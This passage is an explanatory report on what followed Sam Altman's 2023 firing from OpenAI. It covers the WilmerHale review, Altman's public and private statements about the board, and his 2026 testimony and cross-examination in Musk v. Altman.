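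The law firm WilmerHale finished its independent review in March 2024. OpenAI announced that the firm had found the directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This did not exonerate Altman, since conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. In May 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk planned to appeal.

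### Whether Altman ever said more

Altman kept the literal promise in his farewell post within three days, when he reposted the news that he was going to Microsoft. Readers who expected him to give his side of the firing had to wait much longer.

Altman's message to staff on returning dealt mainly with the company's plans. When The Verge asked him soon afterwards about the "misunderstandings" with the board, he offered to discuss "anything forward-looking". He said there would be a time when he was happy to talk about what had happened, "but not now", because he did not want to interfere with the review. Western Balkans University reposted the interview as *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*.

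Altman was less patient in private, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Conway texted him to ask if he had a plan to stop the speculation about the firing. Altman replied that the directors "really want silence", but that he thought the matter should be dealt with soon. He was therefore quiet in public partly because the new board wanted him to be. At Davos he talked about his shock and his gratitude to the staff, but objected when the questions continued, asking whether people really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera".

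The review gave him a reason to wait only until March 2024. On a podcast that year, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Molo later played the clip to the jury. Altman had said at Davos that the board held all the power. Futurism reports that in a later Bloomberg interview he said, with an expletive, that he felt the former directors had wronged both him and the company.

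In May 2026, Altman testified in more detail about his feelings and his reasons for returning. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said he had been so upset that he almost did not come back. He said that working for Microsoft would have made him a lot of money and given him a "much easier life", but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and people and was willing to "run back into a burning building" to save it. Molo pointed out that Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the old board. Altman later answered that, technically, the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors.

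Altman has still not fully answered the directors' complaints in public. He addressed the one about ChatGPT in some detail, but he denied many of the others only in general terms or said he was unaware of them. He now sits on the board that chooses OpenAI's chief executive, and when Molo asked if he would ever fire himself, he said, "I have no current plans to do so."
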